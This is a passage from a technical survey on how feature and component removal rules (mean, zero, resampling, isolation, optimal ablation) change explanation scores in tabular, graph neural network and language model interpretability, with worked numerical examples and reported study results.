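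They tested two types of neural network on tabular data with mean substitution, and four image classifiers with zeros or blurring. They measured calibration error as the KL divergence, this time between the true class frequencies and the model's probabilities. For four tabular datasets, the highest error across the shares of input removed ranged from 0.012 to 0.863, depending on the dataset and network. For the image classifiers, it ranged from 0.037 to 0.418.

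Decker and colleagues show how these errors enter a global explanation, which scores features over a whole dataset. Define the value of a set S of kept features as the amount by which keeping them reduces the model's average cross-entropy loss, compared with replacing everything. They prove that

value of S = baseline bias + information − calibration error

The baseline bias measures how far the model's output is from the true class frequencies when all features are replaced. The information term measures how much information the outputs carry about the true class when the explainer keeps the features in S. If two classes are equally common but the model gives one of them 80% when all features are replaced, the baseline bias is 0.22. A feature that only brings the output back to 50% in every case would be credited with the full 0.22, although it carries no information about which class is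 correct.

They also prove a limit on how far calibration errors can distort the explanation of a single prediction, but this limit is too loose to be useful. With 95% confidence, the mean squared distortion is at most twice the calibration error plus 4.9, but Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their mean squared difference can never exceed 4.

The standard remedy for overconfidence, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number, T. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the model gives the first class a probability of 88%. Setting T to 2 changes the logits to 1 and 0 and lowers the probability to 73%. Developers usually choose T using intact inputs, which can worsen calibration on ablated ones. On a tabular dataset called Credit, choosing T this way raised the basic network's highest calibration error from 0.48 to 0.60. Decker and colleagues' method, ReCalX,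 groups inputs by the share removed and chooses a separate T for each group, which lowered the error to 0.05.

ReCalX also made explanations of image classifiers more stable under small changes to the input. On one tabular dataset, removing the three features it ranked highest and retraining raised the loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the top three in the original ranking.

Temperature scaling can't correct missingness bias, because dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change the top class. In Sridhar and colleagues' tests, the bias on the chest X-rays was 0.165 with ordinary temperature scaling and 0.170 without it. In theory the two should be identical, so the gap roughly indicates the noise in their figures.

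### The objection that the model has changed

A retrained model, like a separate model for every subset of features, is open to the objection that it isn't the model that made the decision. It may also use different features. Suppose a bank's model uses an applicant's income in dollars and ignores a column with the same income in euros. If the bank retrains it with the dollar column hidden in half the files, the new model has to learn to use the euro column. An explainer that removes features in the same way will then give the two columns roughly equal credit, as conditional sampling does. That fairly describes the new model, but the original model never used the euro column.

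A model trained to predict labels from partial inputs learns to estimate how likely each label is given the features that remain, which is also what conditional sampling is meant to estimate. Choosing masked training therefore means, in effect, taking the conditional side in the dispute between marginal and conditional sampling.

Hase and colleagues avoid the objection by using masked training for the model that will be deployed, so the model being explained is the one that makes the decisions. Masked training makes that model slightly less accurate on complete inputs. This approach suits a bank that is about to build a model, but it can't explain a decision that an existing model has already made.

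Jain and colleagues acknowledge that findings about a retrained model may not hold for the original. They suggest using vision transformers, which behaved much the same with and without retraining, so that the explainer can work with the original. This doesn't help people whose model is a convolutional network, and the results on medical scans suggest that it won't always work for vision transformers either.

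Output corrections such as MCal and ReCalX leave the original weights alone, so their defenders can argue that they change only the value function. The original model has a definite output for the complete input, but every explainer has to invent outputs for the other coalitions. On this view, a correction is acceptable if it preserves the prediction being explained. Decker and colleagues guarantee that ReCalX never changes the order of the classes and prove that it preserves the information the outputs carry about the true class. MCal can change the order because W can mix the logits, although it didn't reduce accuracy on intact inputs.

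Preserving the order of the classes doesn't preserve the scores of the features. Suppose a model with two classes uses x₁ and ignores x₂. Its logits are 2 and 0 with x₁ present, and 0 and 0 without it. Let T be 1 for the complete input and 2 when one feature or both are missing:

| Features kept | Probability, uncorrected | Probability, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 50% | 50% |
| x₁ only | 88% | 73% |
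| x₂ only | 50% | 50% |
| both | 88% | 88% |

The correction lowers the Shapley value of x₁ from 38 percentage points to about 31 and raises that of x₂ from 0 to about 7, although the model never uses x₂. The correction treats every input with one missing feature alike, whether or not the model needed that feature. MCal has the same problem when it fits a separate correction for each share of the input removed. A single correction for all shares would correctly give x₂ a score of zero, but it reduces missingness bias less.

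## How the choice changes the scores of nodes and features

To see how much the removal rule changes an explanation, we can keep the model and the input the same, change only the rule and compare the scores. We can do this by hand on a small enough graph.

### Three rules on seven nodes

The following example is made up. Seven nodes have one feature each, with the values 4, 6, 0, 3, 1, 0 and 0, so the dataset mean is 2. We want to explain the output for node v, whose value is 4. Its neighbours a, b and c have the values 6, 0 and 3. For now, the other three nodes affect only the mean. The model has one layer, which averages the values of v and its neighbours, so the output is (4 + 6 + 0 + 3)/4 = 3.25.

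Isolating a lowers the output by 0.917, to (4 + 0 + 3)/3 = 2.333. Setting a to the mean lowers it by 1, to (4 + 2 + 0 + 3)/4 = 2.25, and setting a to zero lowers it by 1.5, to 1.75. The table shows how much the output falls when an explainer removes each neighbour on its own. A negative number means the output rises.

| Neighbour removed | Isolation | Mean substitution | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (value 6) | 0.917 | 1 | 1.5 |
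| b (value 0) | −1.083 | −0.5 | 0 |
| c (value 3) | −0.083 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

All three rules give a the highest score, c the second highest and b the lowest. But c's score is negative under isolation, where c seems to lower the output slightly, and positive under the other two rules, where it raises the output. Ranking the neighbours by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, gives a different order under each rule. Isolation puts b first, the mean puts it second and zero puts it last.

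A short derivation explains the differences. Let n be the number of values in the average (here 4), x_u the value of the removed neighbour u, and r the average of the other n − 1 values. The original output is (x_u + (n − 1)r)/n, and isolating u leaves r. Subtracting one from the other gives the fall for isolation. The other two rules keep n values in the average and change only one of them:

isolation: (x_u − r)/n

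mean substitution: (x_u − μ)/n

zero: x_u/n

Mean substitution compares a neighbour's value with the dataset mean, while isolation compares it with the average of the remaining nodes. The two methods give opposite signs whenever the value lies between these averages. Node c's value of 3, for example, is above the dataset mean of 2 but below 3.33, the average of v, a and b. This could easily happen on a citation network, where papers tend to cite work on their own topic. If all of a paper's neighbours support the same class, the one with the weakest support gets a negative score under isolation, even if it supports that class far more than an average paper does.

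The reference for isolation also differs between neighbours (2.33 for a, 4.33 for b and 3.33 for c), because each is compared with a different set of others. Under attention aggregation, the same derivation gives α(x_u − r), where α is u's attention weight and r is the weighted average of the rest. Mean substitution has no such simple formula under attention, because changing a neighbour's features can also change its weight.

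The methods disagree most clearly about node b. Its value is 0, so it adds nothing to the total, but it counts as a fourth value and lowers the average from 4.33 to 3.25. Isolating b therefore gives it a large negative score, while replacing its value with zero gives it a score of 0. In *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) argue that many edges may be superfluous except for their role in normalisation. Their method, GraphMask, therefore looks for edges whose messages it can replace with a learned baseline without changing the prediction, rather than deleting edges.

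A learned baseline gives another result in the example. If the learned value is 3, replacing all three neighbours gives (4 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 3.25, the same as the original output. All three edges then look superfluous, although the neighbours' values are 6, 0 and 3. GraphMask can avoid this by learning one baseline for many graphs, since a value that happens to suit one graph won't suit the others.

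The rules' results differ more when an explainer removes several neighbours at once, as it does for most coalitions. Removing both a and b leaves an average of 3.5 under isolation, 2.75 under the mean and 1.75 under zero. Isolation doubles the weight of each remaining value from a quarter to a half, so the output rises above its original value.

### Sums, thresholds and a second layer

Suppose the model adds the values instead of averaging them, so that the output for v is 13. Isolation and zero now agree, because a missing value and a value of 0 contribute equally little to a sum:

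| Neighbour removed | Isolation | Mean substitution | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| b | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| c | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Node c now has a positive score under every rule, so the averaging caused its earlier change of sign. Scores under mean substitution differ from those under the other two rules by 2 for every neighbour, and b now gets a negative score under mean substitution because its value is below the mean.

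*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) found a similar contrast in two untrained GNNs that differed only in whether they summed or averaged messages. It compared deleting edges with suppressing their messages, for every possible set of edges in a small graph. The two methods always gave the same output when the GNN summed messages, but their outputs differed by up to 0.41 when it averaged them.

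With a second layer, isolating a node and zeroing its features no longer have the same effect, even when the model sums values. Suppose a has another neighbour, d, with value 1, and the model sums twice. In the first layer, each node adds its neighbours' values to its own, which gives 13 for v, 11 for a, 4 for b and 7 for c. In the second, v adds those four results and gets 35. Isolating a lowers the output to 18, a fall of 17. Setting a's feature to zero lowers it only to 23, a fall of 12. The difference of 5 is what a still passes on to v, 4 from v itself and 1 from d. Suppressing a's messages in both layers would also give a fall of 17, so zeroing a node's features removes less than suppressing its messages.

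These tables leave out random draws because they would give the same scores as the mean. For an average or a sum, entering each of the seven values in turn and averaging the outputs gives the same result as entering their mean, 2. The scores can differ when the model applies a threshold. For example, if the output of the one-layer average is 1 when the average exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, the output for v is 1.

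| Neighbour removed | Isolation | Mean substitution | Zero | Random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6/7 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4/7 |

Setting *a* to the mean lowers the average to 2.25 and the output from 1 to 0. With random draws, the average stays above 3 only if the replacement is more than 5, which is true of one value in seven, so the output falls by 6/7 on average. That one value is *a*'s own 6, so if the explainer leaves *a* out of the draws, the output always falls by 1, as it does with the mean.

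The disagreement about c is larger and doesn't depend on this detail. Three of the seven values (4, 6 and 3) keep the output at 1, as do two of the six left when c is excluded. Replacing c with the mean gives it full credit for the output, the same as a. But the average is then exactly 3, and if the mean were slightly higher, c would get no credit. Isolation gives c no credit because the average without it is 3.33.

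### Two rules in one explanation

GraphSVX uses mean substitution for v's features and isolation for its neighbours, so the two rules together decide how it divides credit between features and nodes. Duval and Malliaros fix this division with a rule they call the relative efficiency axiom:

sum of feature scores = (output with v isolated) − (average prediction)

sum of node scores = (output on the full graph) − (output with v isolated)

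The first line scores v's features in a graph where v has no neighbours. The second line scores the neighbours when v has all its features. Adding the two lines gives the usual efficiency property.

In the seven-node example, which uses the plain average as its output, the output for v is 4 when v is isolated and keeps its feature. GraphSVX estimates the average prediction by isolating v and setting its feature to the mean, which gives 2. The feature scores 4 − 2 = +2, and the three neighbours together score 3.25 − 4 = −0.75.

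If the explainer instead keeps the neighbours connected and fills them with the mean, every value starts at 2 and the output is again 2. Restoring v's feature raises the output to (4 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2.5, so the feature scores +0.5. Then restoring the neighbours raises it to 3.25, so they score +0.75. The scores add up to 1.25 with either method, but the neighbours get a negative score when they are disconnected and a higher score than v's own feature when they are filled with the mean.

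Isolation is only half the reason for this difference. The axiom also requires the explainer to add the feature before any neighbour. An ordinary Shapley value would treat the feature and the three neighbours as four players and average over all orders of arrival. The table compares the results:

| Method | v's feature | a | b | c | Neighbours together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation, feature added first | 2 | 1 | −1.5 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
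| Isolation, all orders | 1.04 | 1.32 | −1.18 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Mean substitution, any order | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Changing v's feature from 2 to 4 raises the output by 2 when v is isolated, because the feature is the only value in the average, but by 0.5 when all three neighbours are present, because it is then one of four values. Adding the feature first therefore gives it its largest possible score. If the explainer added the neighbours first, isolation would produce the same split as mean substitution, 0.5 for the feature and 0.75 for the neighbours. The order doesn't affect the scores under mean substitution because the average always includes four values.

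Under a sum, the feature scores 2 whether or not v has neighbours, and the order no longer matters. The neighbours' combined score still depends on the removal rule. It is 13 − 4 = 9 under isolation but 13 − 10 = 3 under mean substitution, because mean-filled neighbours already add 6 to the total before the explainer restores any of them.

### Comparing a feature with a neighbour

Duval and Malliaros separate features from nodes partly to avoid counting a neighbour's effect towards a feature of the node v as well. They also find it more intuitive to study v's features when v is isolated, and its neighbours when v has all its features.

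The separation also reduces computation, because the number of coalitions for B features and D neighbours falls from 2^(B+D) to 2^B + 2^D. With ten of each, there are 2,048 coalitions instead of 1,048,576.

The first two rows of the last table show that separate sampling doesn't always give the same explanations as joint sampling, although Duval and Malliaros report that it achieves identical explanations with fewer samples. Their proof that GraphSVX computes Shapley values uses every joint coalition of features and nodes, so it applies to the second row. Separate sampling computes the first row, which consists of Shapley values for two smaller games played one after the other.

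They also tested the separation on four synthetic datasets where the right nodes are known, using the same number of samples with and without it:

| Dataset | Accuracy, sampled together | Accuracy, sampled separately |
|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| BA-Community | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.79 | 0.83 |

These gains are modest but consistent. They are evidence that separate sampling ranks nodes at least as well, but they don't show that it divides credit fairly between nodes and features, because the accuracy measures only whether the top-ranked nodes are correct. Only BA-Community has features that differ between nodes.

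Duval and Malliaros present the division of credit between nodes and features as useful to users. On Tree-Grid and Tree-Cycles, the nodes in the pattern an explainer should find account for 85% of the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. On BA-Community they account for only 20%, which Duval and Malliaros attribute to the importance of features and of links to other patterns. The contrast makes sense, but part of it was inevitable because the tree datasets have no informative features and all the credit has to go to nodes.

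In the seven-node example, the neighbours' share of the gap is −60% under GraphSVX's rules and +60% under mean substitution. A user could correctly conclude from GraphSVX's scores that v would have an output of 4 on its own, which is 2 above the base value, and that its neighbours lower that output by 0.75. But it would be wrong to conclude that v's feature matters more to the model than its neighbours do, because that ranking reverses under mean substitution. Although GraphSVX's scores have the same units and add up to a single total, the feature's score describes a node without neighbours, while the neighbours' scores describe a node with them.

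The feature scores also depend entirely on how the GNN treats an isolated node. If few nodes in the training data were isolated, the GNN's outputs for such nodes may be unreliable, and so may the node scores, because they start from the same output. A user who wants to compare features with neighbours could avoid this by replacing both with the mean, but every neighbour would then score zero on graphs like BA-Shapes.

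GraphSVX also lets the user set the division herself, which suggests that Duval and Malliaros don't regard it as a fixed property of the model. She picks a number α between 0 and 1, and GraphSVX rescales the node scores to add up to a share α of the total e and the feature scores to add up to the rest:

new node score = node score × αe / (sum of node scores)

This works badly when the sum of the node scores has the opposite sign to e. In the example, e is 1.25 and the node scores add up to −0.75. With α = 0.5, the formula multiplies each node score by 0.625/(−0.75) = −0.83. Node a goes from +1 to −0.83 and b from −1.5 to +1.25, so a, the neighbour that raised the output most, now appears to lower it.

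For classifiers of whole graphs, Duval and Malliaros score either nodes or features but not both, so the comparison doesn't arise.

### Measurements on trained networks

Few published studies measure how much the scores for a trained GNN change when only the masking rule changes, and Muschalik and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

Heidari and Rabusseau computed exact Shapley values for the same 15 molecules, each with at most 14 atoms, under two rules, filling atoms with the mean and deleting them from the graph. The cosine similarity between their approximation and the exact values was 0.9999 for mean substitution and 0.989 for deletion. As in their test of baselines, they did not compare the exact scores under one rule with those under the other.

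Their results suggest that deletion produces a more complicated value function. The approximation needed more capacity for deletion and was still worse at recovering interactions between pairs of atoms, with a similarity of 0.886 compared with 0.991. Heidari and Rabusseau explain that deleting nodes changes the routes that messages take, which makes the output vary less smoothly from one coalition to the next. The averaging example is a simple case of this, since under isolation each value's weight depends on how many others remain.

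The clearest measurement for features is in GraphSVX's appendix, where Duval and Malliaros tried two versions of mean substitution on BA-Community, a dataset whose important features they knew. GraphSVX identified these features with 65% accuracy when they replaced a feature only at v, and with 100% accuracy when they also replaced it throughout v's neighbourhood. They point out that the dataset defines important features over the whole graph, so v's neighbours carry the same information and can make up for its loss at v.

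In the seven-node example, the single feature scores 0.5 if the explainer replaces it only at v, and 1.25 if it also replaces it at the three neighbours. Duval and Malliaros include the neighbours only when they don't score nodes, because the wider replacement overlaps with the node scores.

*Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking* (Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested how thoroughly two rules remove part of a molecule. It used pairs of molecules that share a fragment but differ elsewhere, and for which a GNN predicted very different solubilities. It then masked everything except the shared fragment. If a rule removes the rest completely, the GNN should make the same prediction for both molecules.

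For pairs whose differing part was attached at a single point, the average gap between the two predictions was 2.81 without masking and 2.08 after setting the masked atoms' features to zero. Most of the gap remained, probably because the GNN could still detect the number of atoms and how they were connected. Replacing the masked part with realistic fragments chosen by a program called CReM reduced the gap to 1.68, which is still far from zero. This figure covers only 454 of the 517 pairs, because CReM couldn't always find a valid replacement.

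The same researchers also checked whether removal changes predictions in the expected direction. They took the 10% of atoms that an explainer said raised a prediction most, masked them and recorded whether the prediction fell. They did the same in reverse for atoms said to lower it. For a task that involves predicting whether a molecule inhibits the enzyme CYP3A4, the results were:

| Explainer that chose the atoms | Features set to zero | Realistic fragments (CReM) |
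|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 84% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 79% | 72% |
| GNNExplainer | 58% | 59% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% |

When Integrated Gradients chose the atoms, zeroing them nearly always moved the prediction in the expected direction, but replacing them did so only slightly more often than chance. The direction of a removal's effect can therefore depend on the rule in trained networks too, as it does for c. The size of the difference is less certain, because results varied widely between models and the two rules didn't always remove the same atoms: CReM replaces a whole ring if any of its atoms is chosen.

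Di Mauro and colleagues come closest to comparing the scores, though for edges instead of nodes. They used Integrated Gradients, which gradually raises every edge from 0 to full strength and adds up each edge's effect on the output along the way. One version scales each edge before the GNN computes degrees or attention weights, so weakening an edge also changes the weights of the others. This corresponds to deleting the edge. The other version scales the edge's message afterwards and leaves those weights unchanged, which corresponds to suppressing the message.

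They ranked the edges by each version's scores, then used each method to remove up to half of them, starting with the highest-ranked. The test covered 11 combinations of dataset and network type, all using GCNs or a newer form of GAT. In nine of them, each ranking produced a larger total fall in output than the other ranking did when edges were removed by the method used to build it. Identical rankings would have produced identical falls, so the choice of method did change which edges ranked highest, though the falls don't show how many edges changed places.

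The results for GNNExplainer were less clear. Di Mauro and colleagues also built two versions of it, and each had the advantage under its own method in only four of the 11 combinations. Rerunning GNNExplainer on the same graph with a different random start often produced a ranking that was only weakly correlated with the previous one. A user who switches removal rules and gets different scores therefore can't tell how much of the change comes from the rule unless she also repeats the run under the old rule.

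## Mean or random replacement inside language models

The seven-node example mostly left out random draws because they give the same scores as the mean when a model only adds or averages. Language models do much more than that, and researchers have compared the two kinds of replacement in them directly. They replace an activation, the list of numbers that one component of the model passes on to later layers, and leave the prompt unchanged. Many of these components are attention heads, which copy information from earlier words in the text to the current one.

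Researchers call this kind of replacement ablation. Later layers need some input, and as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) has no null value for a component's output. Three replacements are common:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to the component's average activation over a set of prompts.
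- Resample ablation uses the component's activation on another prompt, drawn at random. This is marginal sampling applied to activations instead of input features.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compares the first two by splitting a head's activation on a prompt x into two parts:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

A head's activation on a prompt x can be written as μ + δ(x), where μ is its average activation and δ(x) is the part specific to that prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation keeps μ and removes δ(x). Resample ablation keeps μ and replaces δ(x) with δ(x′) from another prompt. For example, if a head writes the name that should come next, μ might signal that the next word is a name and δ(x) that the name is "Mary". Under zero ablation, later layers receive neither signal. Under mean ablation, they receive only the signal for a name. Under resample ablation, they still receive that signal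 but may also receive evidence for "Kevin".

Researchers haven't settled on whether to replace an activation with its mean, with zero or with its value on another prompt. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the mean in all its evaluations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero, but calls it an arbitrary value and repeats the main experiments with the mean. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) takes activations from a randomly chosen second prompt and describes this as standard procedure. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero because mean ablation barely distinguished between groups of heads in preliminary tests.

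### Two methods from 2022

Mean ablation and resample ablation both owe much of their popularity to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI). They found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads form a circuit, a set of components largely responsible for how the model does the task.

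The researchers tested the circuit by replacing the activations of the heads outside it with their means. They chose the mean because setting activations to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average activation as a constant, which the mean preserves.

The mean depends on which prompts are averaged. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would still carry this information, which helps to solve the task. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three different names. They also averaged each sentence template separately, so that an average never mixed activations at a verb and a noun.

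Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues published the same year, argues for random draws. It treats an explanation of a model as a claim about which activations can be swapped between prompts without changing the model's behaviour. If the explanation is that a head is irrelevant to a task, replacing its activation with the one from any other prompt should leave the model's behaviour on that task unchanged.

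*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists three objections by Chan and colleagues to using the mean. It can give the model unfamiliar activations, it can change measured performance unpredictably, and it removes variation that the model may need. Suppose a head records the day of the week as one of seven evenly spaced points on a circle. A random draw always gives a real day, but the mean is the centre of the circle, which represents no day, and training did not determine how later layers respond to it. If they happen to raise the model's output, ablation will seem harmful on prompts where the output was already too high and helpful where it was too low.

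*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* uses the mean. In early tests, the resampling requirement of causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy. The paper acknowledges that the mean is a weaker test but argues that the loss of faithfulness is tolerable.

Activations from real prompts can also produce unfamiliar combinations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for swaps of single coordinates. Suppose a component's activations are pairs of numbers that always lie within 1 of the origin. Both (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) do, but replacing the second coordinate of the first pair with that of the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from the origin. Swapping a head's whole activation avoids this problem, but later layers still receive that head's output from one prompt and the other heads' outputs from another.

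### How far each replacement moves an activation

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) puts all these replacements on one scale. It considers pairs of prompts from two classes and places an activation's own value at +1, its value on the partner prompt at −1 and their midpoint at 0. Suppose a unit's value is 5 on the prompt we're explaining and 3 on its partner, while its average over general text is 1:

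| Replacement | Value | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the same class | 5 | +1 |
| Mean of the two classes | 4 | 0 |
| Random draw from the opposite class | 3 | −1 |
| Mean over general text | 1 | −3 |
| Zero | 0 | −4 |

Only the mean of the two classes is neutral between them. A random draw either leaves the unit unchanged or swaps it completely, so no single draw is neutral, though the average is if the classes are equally common. Zero pushes the unit four times as far from the midpoint as a complete swap does. It would be neutral only if the midpoint were zero, which *Every Ablation Is a Dose* finds is rare for units that specialise in a task. The mean over general text is nearly as bad here, so which prompts are averaged can matter as much as the choice between mean and zero.

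### Choosing the least harmful constant

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) replace a component's output with the same constant on every prompt. Optimal ablation uses the constant that minimizes the expected loss, where the loss measures how far the model's predictions move from its original ones.

Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that minimizes the expected loss, so its loss can't be higher than that of zero, mean or resample ablation. If g(a) is the expected loss when the constant is a, zero ablation has loss g(0) and mean ablation has loss g(μ), where μ is the component's mean output. Neither can be lower than the minimum of g. The loss for resample ablation is the average of g(a) over random draws of a, which can't be lower than the minimum either, provided the draws don't depend on the prompt. In practice, Li and Janson start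 from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, so they find a good constant but not necessarily the best one.

Li and Janson use this result to separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt, such as the fact that the answer is "Mary". Spoofing is the harm from what the replacement adds, such as evidence for "Kevin" or a value that later layers can't process normally. A constant carries no information about the prompt, so a* deletes as much as a random draw does. If the random draw has a higher loss, they attribute all of the excess to spoofing. They don't claim that a* is free of spoofing, because every possible value may convey something.

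They measured the gaps on the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small. They also included counterfactual ablation, which replaces an activation with its value on the same sentence with random new names. This replacement depends on the prompt, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

| Ablation | Optimal loss as a share of this loss, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Reduction in loss from using optimal ablation, circuits of 1,000 edges |
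|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 | not reported |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 | 62% |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 | 88% |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 | 32% |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 | none |

For the median component, two-thirds of the loss under mean ablation and more than four-fifths under resampling were avoidable. On Li and Janson's account, ordinary ablation therefore mostly measures spoofing. The mean did better than random draws in both comparisons of loss, but the two matched the counterfactual ranking of components almost equally closely.

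A replacement can give a low loss without being neutral. If the answer is "Mary" in nine prompts out of ten, the best constant for a head that writes the answer may be one that writes "Mary". The model then gets most prompts right and the head looks unimportant. Li and Janson could reply that they set out to measure the best performance possible without information from the head. The result would still change with the mix of names in the dataset, and it could mislead a user who wanted to know where the model computes the answer.

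The benchmark *MIB* (2025) includes a version of optimal ablation for finding circuits. This version fits one constant per component in advance, with up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent, and uses those constants throughout the search. Fitting them once takes less compute than refitting them for every candidate circuit, but Li and Janson note that the best constants depend on which other components are ablated. Constants fitted one at a time may therefore give a higher loss than means when the explainer ablates many components together.

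### When random draws must cost more

If the loss is a convex function of the activation, resampling must cost at least as much as the mean. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For such a function, the average loss over several values is never lower than the loss at their average (Jensen's inequality), so for every prompt

E[ L(A) ] ≥ L(E[A])

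where A is a random draw of the activation. Suppose an activation is 1 or −1 with equal probability, later layers add it to the output, and the loss is the squared change in the output. Mean ablation sets it to 0, which changes the output by 1 and costs 1. A random draw is right half the time and costs nothing. The rest of the time it changes the output by 2 and costs 4, so resampling costs 2 on average. In a linear model with squared loss, independent draws always cost exactly twice as much as the mean, and the mean is also the optimal constant.

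If the later layers square the activation instead, as in the earlier x² example, a random draw gives a loss of 0 and the mean gives a loss of 1. The loss is no longer convex, because it is zero at both −1 and 1 but positive between them. Later layers of a language model contain many non-linear steps, so convexity can't guarantee that the mean will do less damage. Li and Janson's measurements show that the mean usually did less damage in GPT-2 small on one task.

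The distance between the original activation and its replacement may be part of the reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that estimates from swapping activations include interaction effects, which grow with this distance. On average, the squared distance from the original to an independent draw is twice the squared distance to the mean.

### Removing a few components or keeping only a few

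Recent comparisons suggest that the replacement matters much less when researchers remove a small circuit than when they keep the circuit and replace everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* ran both tests with the same three replacements:

| Test | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the circuit necessary? (replace the circuit) | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Is the circuit sufficient? (share of predictions that survive when only the circuit is kept) | 33% | 5% | 3% |

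In the second test nearly every activation is artificial, so small errors can build up. Resampled components may also supply evidence for other prompts' answers, while zeroed components don't. *Through the Looking Glass* calls zero the most favourable of the three replacements in this test and also the least informative. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) gives another reason for caution about keep-only tests with zero. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, one comparison set of heads preserved accuracy well on its own, but removing it did much less harm than removing the proposed circuit.

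Other studies that removed a few heads also found that different replacements gave similar results. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), replacing five heads in Llama-3.1-8B with zero lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6 points, and replacing them with the mean lowered it by 36.3. The standard deviations were 6.8 and 5.9, so the difference could easily be noise. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied heads that let a model follow examples of addition in which every answer is one too high. Replacing these heads with zero, the mean or values tailored to each prompt made the model return to ordinary addition every time.

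Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) found more variation in a wider test. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, they gave Pythia-410M long strings of symbols and measured how its preference between two answer words shifted with the number of each symbol. They chose small sets of attention heads for each of four symbol orderings, then ablated the same sets with eight different replacements. Even the least effective replacement removed 52% to 81% of the shift, depending on the ordering. But they had set the threshold for success at 85%, so every set failed under at least one replacement.

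Whether zero and the mean agree also depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated units involved in grammar using both methods and compared the drops in accuracy. The correlation between the two was at least 0.988 for Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose mean activations were almost zero. It was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, whose means are often far from zero. Wang and colleagues and Li and Janson all worked with GPT-2, so their evidence against zero may be weaker for newer models. However, the 2025 paper describes its mean as an average over all units in all layers. If that is a single number, it can be close to zero even when the means of individual units aren't.

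Ablation misses some components under every replacement because other components compensate for their loss. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that supply the name only when the usual heads are ablated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well ablating one head at a time identifies such backups, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.603 with zero, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with random noise and 0.753 with the mean. A method that accounts for which other heads are already ablated scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four replacements, a far larger improvement than changing the replacement gave.

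### Why faithfulness scores move

Researchers often summarise a keep-only test as a faithfulness score, the share of the model's performance that the circuit retains. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses the formula

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is a measure of performance and m(nothing) is its value when every component is ablated. The replacement therefore affects the score twice. Suppose the full model scores 4 and the circuit scores 3. If the fully ablated model scores 0, faithfulness is 75%. If another replacement leaves it with a score of 2, faithfulness falls to 50%, even if the circuit still scores 3.

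Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much such choices matter for the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had measured how far the model favours the correct name over the other one, and reported that the circuit kept 87% of this gap. Their formula didn't subtract the score of a fully ablated model. Miller and colleagues varied the test and found that

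- resampling gave lower scores than the mean, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole components
- ablating individual connections between components gave higher scores than ablating whole components, with a median well over 100% in one version
- ablating at every word position, instead of only those outside the circuit, gave lower scores
- averaging over more prompts to compute the mean activation gave higher scores.

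Some combinations gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit favoured the wrong name. The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentage is calculated. Suppose the full model's gap between the names is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's gap is 2 on both. Averaging the gaps first gives 2/2.5 = 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the same circuit by averaging the percentages instead.

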